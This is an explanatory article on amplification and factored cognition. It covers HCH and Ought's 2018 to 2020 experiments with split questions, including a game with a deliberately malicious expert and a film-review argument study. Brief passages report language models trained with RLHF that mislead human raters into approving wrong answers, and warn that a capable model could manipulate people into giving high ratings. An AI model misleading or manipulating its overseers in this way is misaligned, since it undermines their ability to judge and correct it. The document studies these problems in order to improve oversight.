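# Dependence of decomposed human judgments on how questions are framed and split

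## What amplification is and where the choice of split enters

Amplification is a proposal for judging, and then training, artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose answers no unaided person can check. The judge of an answer consults many copies of a person or an AI model, each of which works on one small part of the question. The judge uses their reports to reach a verdict, which developers use in place of an ordinary rating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), published the central idea in 2016. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested parts of it with human participants between 2018 and 2020. The proposal does not specify how a judge should divide a question, and two sensible divisions might lead to opposite verdicts. Amplification would then define several standards of a helpful answer instead of the single one its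 designers hoped for.

### Why a rating is not enough

Developers of language models rely heavily on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when they cannot, by giving people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the model did no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

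People also misjudge what will help them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, showed 126 users pairs of step-by-step plans for solving mathematics and trivia questions, asked which plan would help more, and then had them follow one picked at random. Users preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. The questions had known answers and took at most three minutes.

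In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items of the kind that people overseeing AI must assess, such as whether a model is deceiving its user. Committees of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and the AI model was right on 65.3%. Shi and colleagues picked datasets that were hard for models, so the results don't measure accuracy on everyday questions, but on items like these an unaided human rating is weak evidence of the right answer.

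Waiting to see how a decision turns out can take too long. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where each new piece of evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive. They also warn against the shortcut of training a model to maximise reported satisfaction, since a capable model could learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings.

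In amplification, a human still gives the verdict but has far more help in reaching it. An answer counts as helpful if the person would approve of it after a large number of assistants had looked into the facts, drawbacks and risks, whereas ordinary rating only requires that the person reading it approves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "amplified oversight" for the wider family of methods in which AI extends human judgment.

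### From small questions to HCH

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces amplification with a thought experiment. It starts with the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer, then lets you hand out up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but works so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. Your answer can then draw on about 25 hours of thinking. If each of the 100 copies has 100 copies of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

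*Factored cognition* is the general name for doing a complex mental task through small pieces of work by people who each see little of the whole. Its two main uses are *factored generation*, in which people split the work of producing an answer, and *factored evaluation*, in which they split the work of checking an answer that someone else produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with the trivial task of finding all the nouns in a sentence. A participant in factored generation lists the nouns, while a participant in factored evaluation says whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer. Ought moved to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Factored evaluation is the use that matters for judging an AI's answers.

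Christiano and colleagues describe a single step of amplification more exactly. Call the human H and the current AI model X. Given a question Q, H writes a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer A₁. H writes another, and after k rounds H gives an answer A to the original question. The full record is

(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

H contributes only the subquestions and the final answer to this record. A *split* is a particular choice of subquestions. A *combining rule* turns the subanswers into an answer to the whole question, and it may be an explicit formula or H's judgment on reading them. The *root question* is the question at the top of the tree.

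For some questions, the split hardly matters. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5,019. The person at the top asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950, adds these to a final 5,019 and reports 1,761,669. Someone else might split the other number, ask for 351 × 5,000 and 351 × 19, and get back 1,755,000 and 6,669. These add up to the same total because the rules of arithmetic determine how the parts combine.

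HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is amplification with no limit on the number of consultations. Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post first published in January 2016, defines it using a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without end.

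A commenter asked how the process ever stops. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the tower of copies grows forever and no one does any work. The process finishes if Hugh answers the questions that are easy enough and breaks the rest into smaller ones. So answering any question too hard for Hugh alone requires someone to choose how to split it, and usually requires thousands of such choices.

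Christiano called HCH "our best way to precisely specify" a person's "enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what the person would conclude with ample time and help. Christiano said it had "plenty of problems" but knew of nothing better. Another version of *Humans Consulting HCH* describes it as "a pretty problematic model". Christiano hoped that practical versions would follow the person's enlightened judgment if the person was suitably prudent and wise, and conceded in the comments that the definition may not single out one way of answering even for a given person.

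Nobody can build HCH, but developers can approximate it by training a model M to imitate the answers of a person who has access to M, then repeating the process with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this combination of person and model as Amp(M). Alternatively, developers can train M with Amp(M)'s verdicts as the reward.

The model learns from the output of the tree. Christiano and colleagues note that training discards the tree, and that the finished model will usually not reason the same way. A user who asks the model for advice therefore gets a conclusion shaped by a split they never see.

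Their paper also explains why the split matters so much in amplification. A program that learns Go by playing against itself can try any strategy, since the rules of the game determine who won. Amplification has no such outside score, and what counts as a good answer is, in the paper's words, "only implicit in the decomposition and recomposition strategy". Christiano and colleagues' experiments could not test this, because their tasks had correct answers and a split could only be better or worse at reaching them. They trained models on five computational tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The models learned almost as fast as models trained directly on the correct answers.

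### One job offer, two splits

Ought named "What career should I pursue?" as one of the questions it most wanted AI to help with. In an invented case of that sort, a user in Manchester has a job offer from a firm in Singapore and asks an AI model whether to take it. The model drafts two replies, one advising the user to accept and one to decline. Both read well. A judge has to decide which is more helpful but cannot tell just by reading them, so they split the question.

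Suppose the judge splits the question by topic, into money, career and family. The helper on money reports that after tax and rent the user would be £9,000 a year better off. The helper on career reports that the user would probably be leading a team two years sooner than at home. The helper on family reports that the user would see their mother, who is 76 and lives alone, twice a year rather than every month. The judge weighs two gains against one loss and picks the reply that advises the user to accept.

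Now suppose the judge asks what the user would regret about each choice. If the user accepts and regrets it, the reason will probably be that they missed their mother's last healthy years, which they cannot get back. If the user declines and regrets it, the reason will be a slower career and smaller savings, though they have had two similar offers in the past four years. The judge chooses the option with the milder regret and picks the reply that advises the user to decline.

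The two verdicts differ because the subquestions led helpers to report different things about the same life, though no helper made a mistake. When the question was split by topic, nobody had reason to mention that some losses are permanent. The helper on family was asked how things would change and gave an accurate answer in visits per year. When the question was split by regret, missing out on £9,000 a year seemed only a mild disappointment, because someone looking for the worst thing that could happen is likely to give little weight to a steady benefit. There is also no fixed rate for weighing pounds against visits.

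The judge could ask more subquestions, and the answers might change either decision. A fourth subquestion under the split by topic, about which of the changes the user could later undo, might well turn "accept" into "decline". A question about ordinary good years under the split by regret might turn "decline" into "accept". So the disagreement between two small trees doesn't prove that two very large ones would disagree.

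The same difficulty appears in an example from *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller. Someone is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One expert says the risks outweigh the benefits, another says the operation pays for itself within ten years, and the person cannot tell who is right. Stuhlmüller proposes starting with questions whose answers the person can check, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, or which factors the latest clinical trial mentions. The person then asks what to decide, given how the options compare on those factors. Anyone can verify that a list matches the Reddit posts, but the posts may not cover the right factors, and a judge who starts from the clinical trial may pass a different list up the tree.

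### Five things that can change the verdict

The two trees for the job offer differ in both their subquestions and their combining rules. The judge changed the rule along with the split because counting gains against losses suits a list of topics, and comparing the worst outcomes suits a pair of regrets. Real cases also involve several changes at once. Five sources of variation are worth separating, because evidence about one may not apply to the others.

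The split is the choice of subquestions. Ought's taxonomy warns that a person who chooses a bad subquestion, and does not say how far to rely on the result, can spoil the answer to the whole question. Splitting does not guarantee better judgment. In one condition of the study by Shi and colleagues, a model divided each task into subtasks for the raters. Committee accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items the model got wrong when working alone. The model had also filled in most of the subtasks itself (96% on one dataset), so the raters were largely reviewing its answers, which may explain the drop more than the splitting does.

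Wording can vary while the split stays the same. The judge might ask what the user's mother would lose if the user left, or what she would gain if the user stayed. The facts are the same, but the helper may answer in a different tone, or give a different number if the judge asks for one. *Framing* here covers the wording of a question, its place in the order of questions, and the choice of which claims to treat as basic. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the related point that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, so a judge may confirm a true statement and still adopt an interpretation that someone else chose for them.

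The context each judge sees also matters. If the user's message mentioned that a sister lives next door to their mother, a helper who sees only the subquestion about family won't know this. Ought's taxonomy lists several arrangements, from helpers who see only one question to helpers who can inspect a record of the entire tree. The record is useful because when no one sees the whole tree, every step can look sensible to the person taking it even though the overall result is wrong.

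Changing the rule for combining subanswers can reverse the verdict even if every subanswer stays the same. If the job offer scores +1 for money, +1 for career and −1 for family, a simple sum favours accepting. If family counts three times as much, the total is −1. Christiano and colleagues leave this step to the human, who reads the subanswers and decides, and they acknowledge that combining the parts in the transit example requires value judgments about benefits and acceptable risks. Ought considered an alternative in which the person writes a simple program to combine the subanswers. This makes the rule visible, but someone must still choose the weights.

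The last choice is the person and the instructions they are given. Rafael Harth, another commenter on Christiano's post, observed that HCH is a family of schemes, one for each choice of a human h and a thinking time t. A judge who once emigrated and was glad of it may read the helpers' reports differently from one who came home early. Instructions matter at least as much, since they can settle the other choices in advance. For example, if every judge is told to check for losses that the user cannot reverse, the question missing from the split by topic appears in every tree.

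The issue is whether the verdict on the root question survives changes in these five things, and what to conclude if it does not. Two people who disagree about 351 × 5,019 can work out the product to see who is wrong, but the judge of the job offer has no comparable check, because amplification treats the tree's verdict as the best available account of what a helpful answer is. Theorists of debate, a neighbouring method in which two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, make a similar assumption. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, and prove on that basis that a dishonest model cannot get away with lying. Such a proof is useful, but it does not address the Manchester case, in which nobody lied.

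## What Ought's experiments of 2018 to 2020 found

Ought ran its experiments on questions with known answers, such as programming puzzles, exam questions and claims about film reviews, so the researchers could see when splitting a question had led people to a wrong answer. Nobody can do that for the job offer in Manchester. Humans did all the work. As late as July 2018, Ought had tried factored cognition only informally, with one person at a time working through a tree of questions. It had also asked people how likely various political statements and numerical estimates were to be true, and asked again after they had thought longer, but nobody in that project split a question. Experiments with groups began that autumn.

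### Relay programming

In the relay experiments, participants took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles from the website Project Euler. A typical puzzle asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first person spent ten minutes reading the puzzle, making notes in a shared document and writing code. The next person then took over the notes and code. Ought did not tell anyone how to divide the work, because it wanted to see what strategies people would come up with.

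Ought reported that 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in total, and solved four. The result is better than it sounds because 15 of the puzzles received fewer than five attempts, or at most 40 minutes of work each. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, and Ought had not carefully compared their results with those of people working in the ordinary way, so it could not tell how many of the failures came from dividing the work.

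Handovers clearly slowed the work, though, because newcomers could spend most of a turn reading what others had tried. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. The relays went better when people used part of their turn to prepare for the next one, by restating the problem more simply, writing tests for finished parts or listing good next steps.

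Project Euler checks every answer, so a bad division of the work can waste time or leave a puzzle unsolved, but it can't produce two different answers that are both accepted. The relays are therefore evidence about how much splitting the work slows people down or keeps them from solving puzzles, but they provide little evidence about whether different splits lead to the same answer.

### Factored generation

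In late 2018 Ought also ran seven one-hour online sessions with Mosaic, a web app it had built for trees of questions and answers. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Each participant saw one small task at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and could answer it or pass subquestions to others.

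The groups solved only a few of the questions they tried. Ought attributed this mainly to a lack of time, since a group needed at least one to two hours for a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, and the sessions lasted an hour. It was confident that the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Its overall impression was that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", but it warned against drawing conclusions from sessions meant mainly for learning how to run such experiments.

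Ought carried some practical lessons into its later work. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought decided to limit how much text each person could read and write instead, for example to 400 characters. It also began using "oracles", participants with full background information who answer the least interesting subquestions directly so the group doesn't have to expand those branches. It found that participants needed shared norms about things like whether to use up a time allowance or hand back what was left.

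Stuhlmüller confirmed that the people in these early experiments already knew the research and its aims. They met in a chat, discussed what had gone wrong and collected strategies in a shared document. Training together is a sensible way to make splitting work, but it probably also leads people to split questions in similar ways. Agreement between their answers would therefore not have shown that strangers' answers would agree.

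### Why Ought turned to checking answers

Ought switched to factored evaluation in March 2019 for four reasons. One was that an answer, such as a completed Sudoku, is easier to check than to produce. Another was that if experts, or AI models trained in the usual way, can already produce good answers, it is enough to judge those answers without rebuilding that ability out of small pieces.

Factored generation had also needed extremely large trees for any interesting task. Ought could shrink a tree by letting oracles answer whole branches and letting an opponent choose to expand the branches where splitting seemed most likely to fail. But using an opponent to look for failures already makes the process close to factored evaluation.

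The remaining reason concerned training. A model that cannot imitate a demonstration exactly will do something slightly different, and the demonstration does not show how much worse that is. When a judge compares two answers, the comparison gives a measure of how much worse one is than the other, which developers can use as a reward.

### A game with an honest and a malicious expert

Ought's first factored evaluation experiments were a game in which a judge had to say what a reviewer for the music website Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read all of it each proposed an answer. One was honest, while the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Nobody could lie about what the review said or where a quotation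 came from, so the judge could rely only on quotations.

Each question to the experts started a new round of the game. Both experts answered it, and a different judge, under the same limits, had to decide which answer was honest. That judge could ask further questions, each starting another round, until a judge chose an answer without asking anything.

In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller used the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice mixed with wood pulp. A judge who has not read the Wikipedia article must decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert says the approach had fundamental problems, while the other says it was workable and blames military commanders for opposing it. The judge asks for the best argument for one answer and is told that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the material. The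 judge then asks how strong this argument is, whether a particular objection would defeat it if true, and whether the objection is true. At the bottom of this tree of questions, a judge only has to compare two quotations, one about the material being bulletproof and the other, plainly more relevant, about the presenters' doubts that it would work at full size.

Stuhlmüller added that the judge's opening question may not have been the best one. A judge who instead asked why the British abandoned the plan might have heard much more about the commanders. The article could show which line of questioning led to the right answer in this case, but the judge cannot read it.

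By October 2019 more than 60 people were together spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments. Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably, even for reading questions. It published no figures for how often the honest expert won. Even careful participants sometimes misread a question or a text, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and take a vote.

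The trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments and asked 42 subquestions on one tree over more than two months without answering the top-level question. Ought then introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. This allowed games to finish, but the verdict now depended on which branch the experts picked.

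Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as people played. Mostly they didn't. Participants found tricks that suited the rules of the game and Pitchfork reviews but seemed unlikely to help with open-ended questions. Four strategies looked promising enough for Ought to describe:

- In Claim Validation, designed by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge divides each answer into separate claims, then asks the experts for evidence on each claim and for arguments about whose evidence is better.
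- In Malicious Credences, designed by Liam Donovan, the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it may mislead, then asks for the evidence that would help most.
- In What Procedure Should I Use?, designed by Paul Christiano and William Saunders, the judge asks the experts how to decide between the two answers, then follows that procedure.
- In Saunders's Factored Justification, and Mati Roy's similar Factored Explanation, the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, and judges check the arguments.

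All four strategies can be applied to the same question about the same review, so they are rival ways of splitting it. A judge using Claim Validation looks for unsupported statements, while one using Malicious Credences looks for misleading emphasis, so an answer could pass one and fail the other. Ought thought that none of the strategies was sufficient alone, and it published no comparison of their verdicts. Asking the experts for a procedure does not avoid the choice of split, because one of them wants the wrong answer to win and will recommend a procedure accordingly. The judge then has to choose between procedures instead of answers.

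Ought decided that its own staff would design strategies from then on and would test them on small trees first.

### The film review study

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which reported its most complete experiment. An expert wrote out an argument in advance, and other people judged its steps separately, much as in Factored Justification. The judges asked no questions this time.

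For each of 51 Roger Ebert film reviews, an expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false, and Ought used this opinion as the correct answer. The expert then built a claim tree, which supports the root claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert who had read the review added rebuttals, which also had to be quotations. A rebuttal might show that the first expert had taken a phrase out of context.

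Ought prepared each claim at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they saw the root claim with supporting quotations and rebuttals. At depth 2, Ought placed subclaims between the root claim and the quotations. Each judge then saw one step of the argument. Some judges had to assume that all the subclaims were true and say how likely this made the root claim. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and said how likely it was. Every judge gave a credence from 0% to 100% and explained it in writing.

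Ought analysed the 49 trees that had at least four judgments on every step. The root claim was true in 24 of them and false in 25. Ought collected 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where the trees had 4.2 steps on average.

Ought turned these credences into a verdict using a rule with two adjustable numbers, a percentile and a threshold. The percentile reduced the several judgments on a step to a single figure. For example, if four judges gave 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A step counted as valid if its figure was above the threshold. The root claim counted as true only if every step was valid, which Ought called "weakest-link" semantics.

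At depth 0, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median credence was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of the 51 claims. Any success the judges had at depths 1 and 2 therefore came from the evidence in the tree, not from prior knowledge or obvious clues in the wording.

Ought most wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so it prioritized *precision*, the share of accepted claims that were true. It also measured *recall*, the share of true claims that were accepted, and *accuracy*, the share of all verdicts that were correct. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

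| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

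Ought said it had restricted its analysis to 49 trees, but the figures for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51. The columns therefore do not compare exactly the same set, though the two extra claims make little difference to the averages.

A larger problem is that Ought chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, which can inflate precision. In the depth 0 column, precision is 1.00 even though the judges saw no evidence and did no better than chance, because the search found a setting under which two claims passed, both of them true. The precision of 0.91 at depth 2 also calls for caution, since it is based on 11 accepted claims. Rejecting all 49 claims without reading them would have been right on 25, compared with 34 for the best setting at depth 2.

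Judges found more weak steps in the arguments for false claims than in those for true claims. Using the 25th percentile, Ought found nine false claims whose trees contained a step below 25%, and only one true claim. This is some evidence that people can catch a bad argument while seeing only one step of it. But rejecting just those ten claims would still have meant accepting the other 16 false ones.

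### The same judgments under different rules

Ought collected several judgments on each step, expecting this to smooth out occasional mistakes, but judges who read the same text disagreed widely about the same step. They also leaned towards belief, with a mean credence above 50% on most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to all the judges, but they never all found a false claim obviously false.

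When judges disagree this much, the verdict depends heavily on how the rule handles it. Ought illustrated this with three settings for the depth 2 trees. The numbers of accepted claims in the table are calculated from the proportions Ought reported.

| | 1st percentile, threshold 29% | 25th percentile, threshold 50% | 50th percentile, threshold 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
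| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Recall | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| True claims accepted | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| False claims accepted | 1 | 8 | 4 |

The judgments are the same in every column. The number of accepted claims rises from 10 in the first setting to 20 in the second, so at least 10 of the 49 verdicts change. The third setting has as many accepted claims as the first, but three fewer of them are true and three more are false, so at least six verdicts differ.

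With seven or eight judges on a step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest credence given. A tree at depth 2 received about 32 judgments, so under the first setting one sceptic could be enough to reject the claim. The 50th percentile is the median, so under the third setting half the judges on every step must be fairly confident. Both policies are reasonable. A hospital checking a dangerous treatment might want the first, and a newspaper choosing which film to recommend might accept something looser.

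Ought could rank its settings by comparing their results with the experts' opinions. Few of the possible settings gave high precision and accuracy, and Ought called the method "brittle in its current form". Anyone judging the Singapore job offer would also have to choose a rule, but would have no way to rank the results.

People in Ought's experiments could not agree on individual steps, even though the steps were short and concerned a single film review. Such disagreement is also a problem for amplification more generally. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current amplification proposals assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but experts will probably keep disagreeing about some of the subtasks in hard research questions. Splitting still helps if the subtasks are easier to judge than the whole question, but it is not yet known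 whether they are.

### What quotations leave out

Ought went through the trees one by one to understand the errors, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that had passed and 12 true claims that had failed. The precision it reported for this setting implies that eight false claims passed, not nine.

One false claim that passed was "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these will naturally think of teenagers. But the reviewer meant that the activists were immature adults, and the review mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate.

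Ought described such cases in terms of probability. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text of the review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The quotation alone makes the claim more likely than not, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. The judge needs to see the relevant part of the review, and rebuttals were limited to 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases the corrective details were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, so no short extract could convey them. Irony and figurative language added to the difficulty, because readers without context tend to take words literally.

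This kind of error can occur even if every judge reasons well. Given those two quotations, 60% is a sensible credence. The error arose when someone reduced the review to extracts, and no later step could correct it. More judges would not have helped, since they would all have read the same extracts.

True claims could fail for a similar reason. A paragraph in one film review describes Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with one indignity after another until she snaps. She looks after a racist at the nursing home where she works, gets stuck behind a truck belching black smoke, and has the twist of her novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole is clearly positive about the film, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so an expert trying to show that the reviewer liked it has nothing good to quote. Indirect or ambiguous evidence like this contributed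 to six of the 12 failures among true claims.

Subclaims can lose context too. For another film, an expert claimed that the reviewer was glad its political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The expert gave four subclaims: the reviewer emphasised the film's commentary on Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None connects the excitement to the politics, though together they seem to support the root claim. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert could not point it out because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and no sentence in the review stated what was missing from the argument.

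A different split might well have changed the verdict here. If the expert had included the subclaim that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, a judge would have looked for a supporting quotation and found none, and the root claim would have failed under the weakest-link rule. Eight of the false claims that passed involved judges overlooking missing evidence in this way, and eight involved steps that were too complicated. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees also contributed substantially to eight of the 12 failures among true claims, and in three of them the subclaims were more specific than necessary. These are Ought's own diagnoses of individual trees, and it did not rebuild any of the trees to see if the verdict would change.

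### Which comparisons Ought made

The film review study varied three things that could affect a verdict. Ought gave several people the same step, in the same words, and measured how much their judgments differed. It measured how much the verdict depended on the combining rule by changing the percentile and threshold, but reported results only for weakest-link rules, not for alternatives such as an average across the steps. It also varied the depth of the tree while keeping the root claim the same.

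Comparing trees of different depths comes closest to comparing rival splits, but it is a poor substitute. A deeper tree has more steps, and under a weakest-link rule each extra step is another chance to fail, whatever it contains. Judges of root claims also saw up to 400 characters of subclaims at depth 2, compared with 200 characters of supporting quotations at depth 1, though some of the extra text was uninformative standard phrasing. A difference between depths could therefore come from the subclaims the expert chose, the number of steps or the amount of text.

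Ought found no clear difference between depths 1 and 2. Judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones at depth 1, and ten true claims and one false one at depth 2. With these totals, the two depths could have disagreed on as few as two of the 49 claims or as many as 22. Ought named such disagreements as among the most interesting subjects for further work. It also put the trees, the judgments and the judges' explanations online, so a reader could still count the disagreements.

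Ought never compared two splits of equal depth for the same claim. Each review had one root claim, supported by one expert's subclaims. A direct test would have two experts build separate depth 2 trees for the same claim, and different groups of people judge each tree. Another group would also need to judge the first tree again, because Ought's judges disagreed so much that two groups might reach opposite verdicts on an identical tree. Without that repeat, nobody could tell how much of a difference came from the split. Ought also did not test changes of wording, such as giving judges the same claim in positive and negative forms.

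### Limitations, remedies and the missing follow-up

Ought called the study exploratory and listed its weaknesses. The same expert wrote the claim and the tree, under instructions to choose claims that a depth 2 tree would support best. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. The claims stayed close to the text because the trees were small, so the results may be weak evidence about questions that need longer chains of inference. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the study, the number of judgments varied between steps, and some people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid such overlaps when scheduling, and it excluded judges who reported having seen too much.

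Most of these weaknesses should have made the task easier, especially at depth 2, but the results were still mixed. Ought concluded that it had evidently not just happened to find a narrow set of convenient claims.

Ought proposed a remedy for nearly every problem. Rebuttals could be claims with their own supporting quotations, which would have let the second expert explain the gap in the argument about the Chinese film. Several people could review each root claim before anyone built a tree for it. Larger trees could have simpler steps and leave room for indirect evidence, such as the paragraph about Ruth. Experimenters could write the claims separately from the trees, give every judge the same amount of text, and fix the percentile and threshold in advance. They could also begin with arguments about arithmetic, where judges should disagree less. Ought hadn't tried any of these remedies and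 said it could not be confident that they would work.

Ought does not appear to have tried them later either. In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" on limited sets of questions within about a year. But Ought (2020), which introduced a forecasting tool called Elicit, reported that the organization had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. Ought's *Updates* page lists no experiments on splitting with human participants after January 2020, and its later work on splitting used language models.

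Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, left the only comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), a short post announcing the study. Dai asked, without getting a reply, whether this had been the final update, since the results did not seem very conclusive and the promised experiments had not appeared.

Stuhlmüller gave a partial explanation in August 2022, writing that choosing a task had been about as hard as choosing a method, and that when an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether the method or the choice of task was at fault. Stuhlmüller added that the findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". This is a reason to be careful with the film review results. Much of the disagreement may have come from unclear instructions or ambiguous claims and might shrink in a better experiment. Good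 results on film reviews also would not have shown that the method works for medical or career decisions.

In the same month, a participant in *AMA: Ought* (2022), an online question-and-answer session with Ought's staff, asked whether anyone was still researching factored cognition. One reply was "Outside of Elicit, not sure", and another named a few researchers at universities and AI companies who were interested. No other group appears to have repeated the film review study.

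In a related experiment, described in the AI debate talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, members of New York University's debate team argued about a story in front of a judge who had not read it, and they could show the judge verified quotations. The set-up resembles Ought's 2019 game, but one judge followed the whole debate, so nobody had to combine separate verdicts. Shi and colleagues gave human raters divided tasks in 2026, but they divided each task in only one way, so their study also leaves open whether a second way would have led to the same answers.

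## The view that enough amplification leads to one answer

The two trees for the Manchester job offer have five subquestions in total, and Ought's deepest film review trees had about four steps each. An optimist can say that judges reach opposite verdicts at this scale only because they stop too early. HCH puts no limit on consultations, so a person inside it can try different splits and find out why the results differ. On this view, two splits that disagree are like two people who get different totals for the same bill. At least one of them has missed something, and further checking will show what.

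### Checking one split against another

Suppose the judge of the job offer has 100 helpers, each of whom has 100 helpers of their own. The judge passes the user's whole message to 50 helpers, instead of asking about money, career and family, and asks each one to choose a different split and report a verdict with reasons. The other 50 compare the reports. A helper who compares the report based on topics with the one based on regrets will notice that only the second mentions that the user cannot get back lost time with their mother. Another will notice that only the report based on topics gives much weight to an extra £9,000 a year. The judge sends both observations to everyone and asks for new verdicts.

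A judge who would have started with topics and a judge who would have started with regrets now see much the same reports, so it matters less which split each thought of first. If they disagreed because of a missing fact or an ambiguous word, the comparison should reveal that. The same method might have helped with some of Ought's film reviews, where a second group working from different extracts could have reported that one of the supposed high-school activists was a college graduate.

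But all 50 helpers may overlook the same question. If none of them asks whether the user's visa depends on keeping the job, every report will leave it out, and comparing the reports won't reveal the gap. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, made a similar point in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). He described amplification and debate as quick ways of evaluating a very large computation, which someone could in principle carry out in full by following every branch. Following every branch removes the choice of where to look, but if people make systematic errors, the full computation may be wrong too.

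Someone also has to settle any disagreement that remains. Given identical reports, one judge may side with the majority of the splits and another with the split whose report describes the worst potential loss. The judge can hand this choice to more helpers, but they may disagree about it too. So the optimist needs a reason to think that the process converges on one answer as it grows. Ought's comparison of trees at two depths was much too small to provide one. The closest thing to a theoretical reason is in Christiano's work on what a judge would have to know.

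### Ascription universality

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what it means for a judge to be better informed than any simpler computation. The aim was safety, because a judge with all the information an AI system has can notice when the system is doing something harmful. Christiano called this property *ascription universality* and presented the definition as preliminary.

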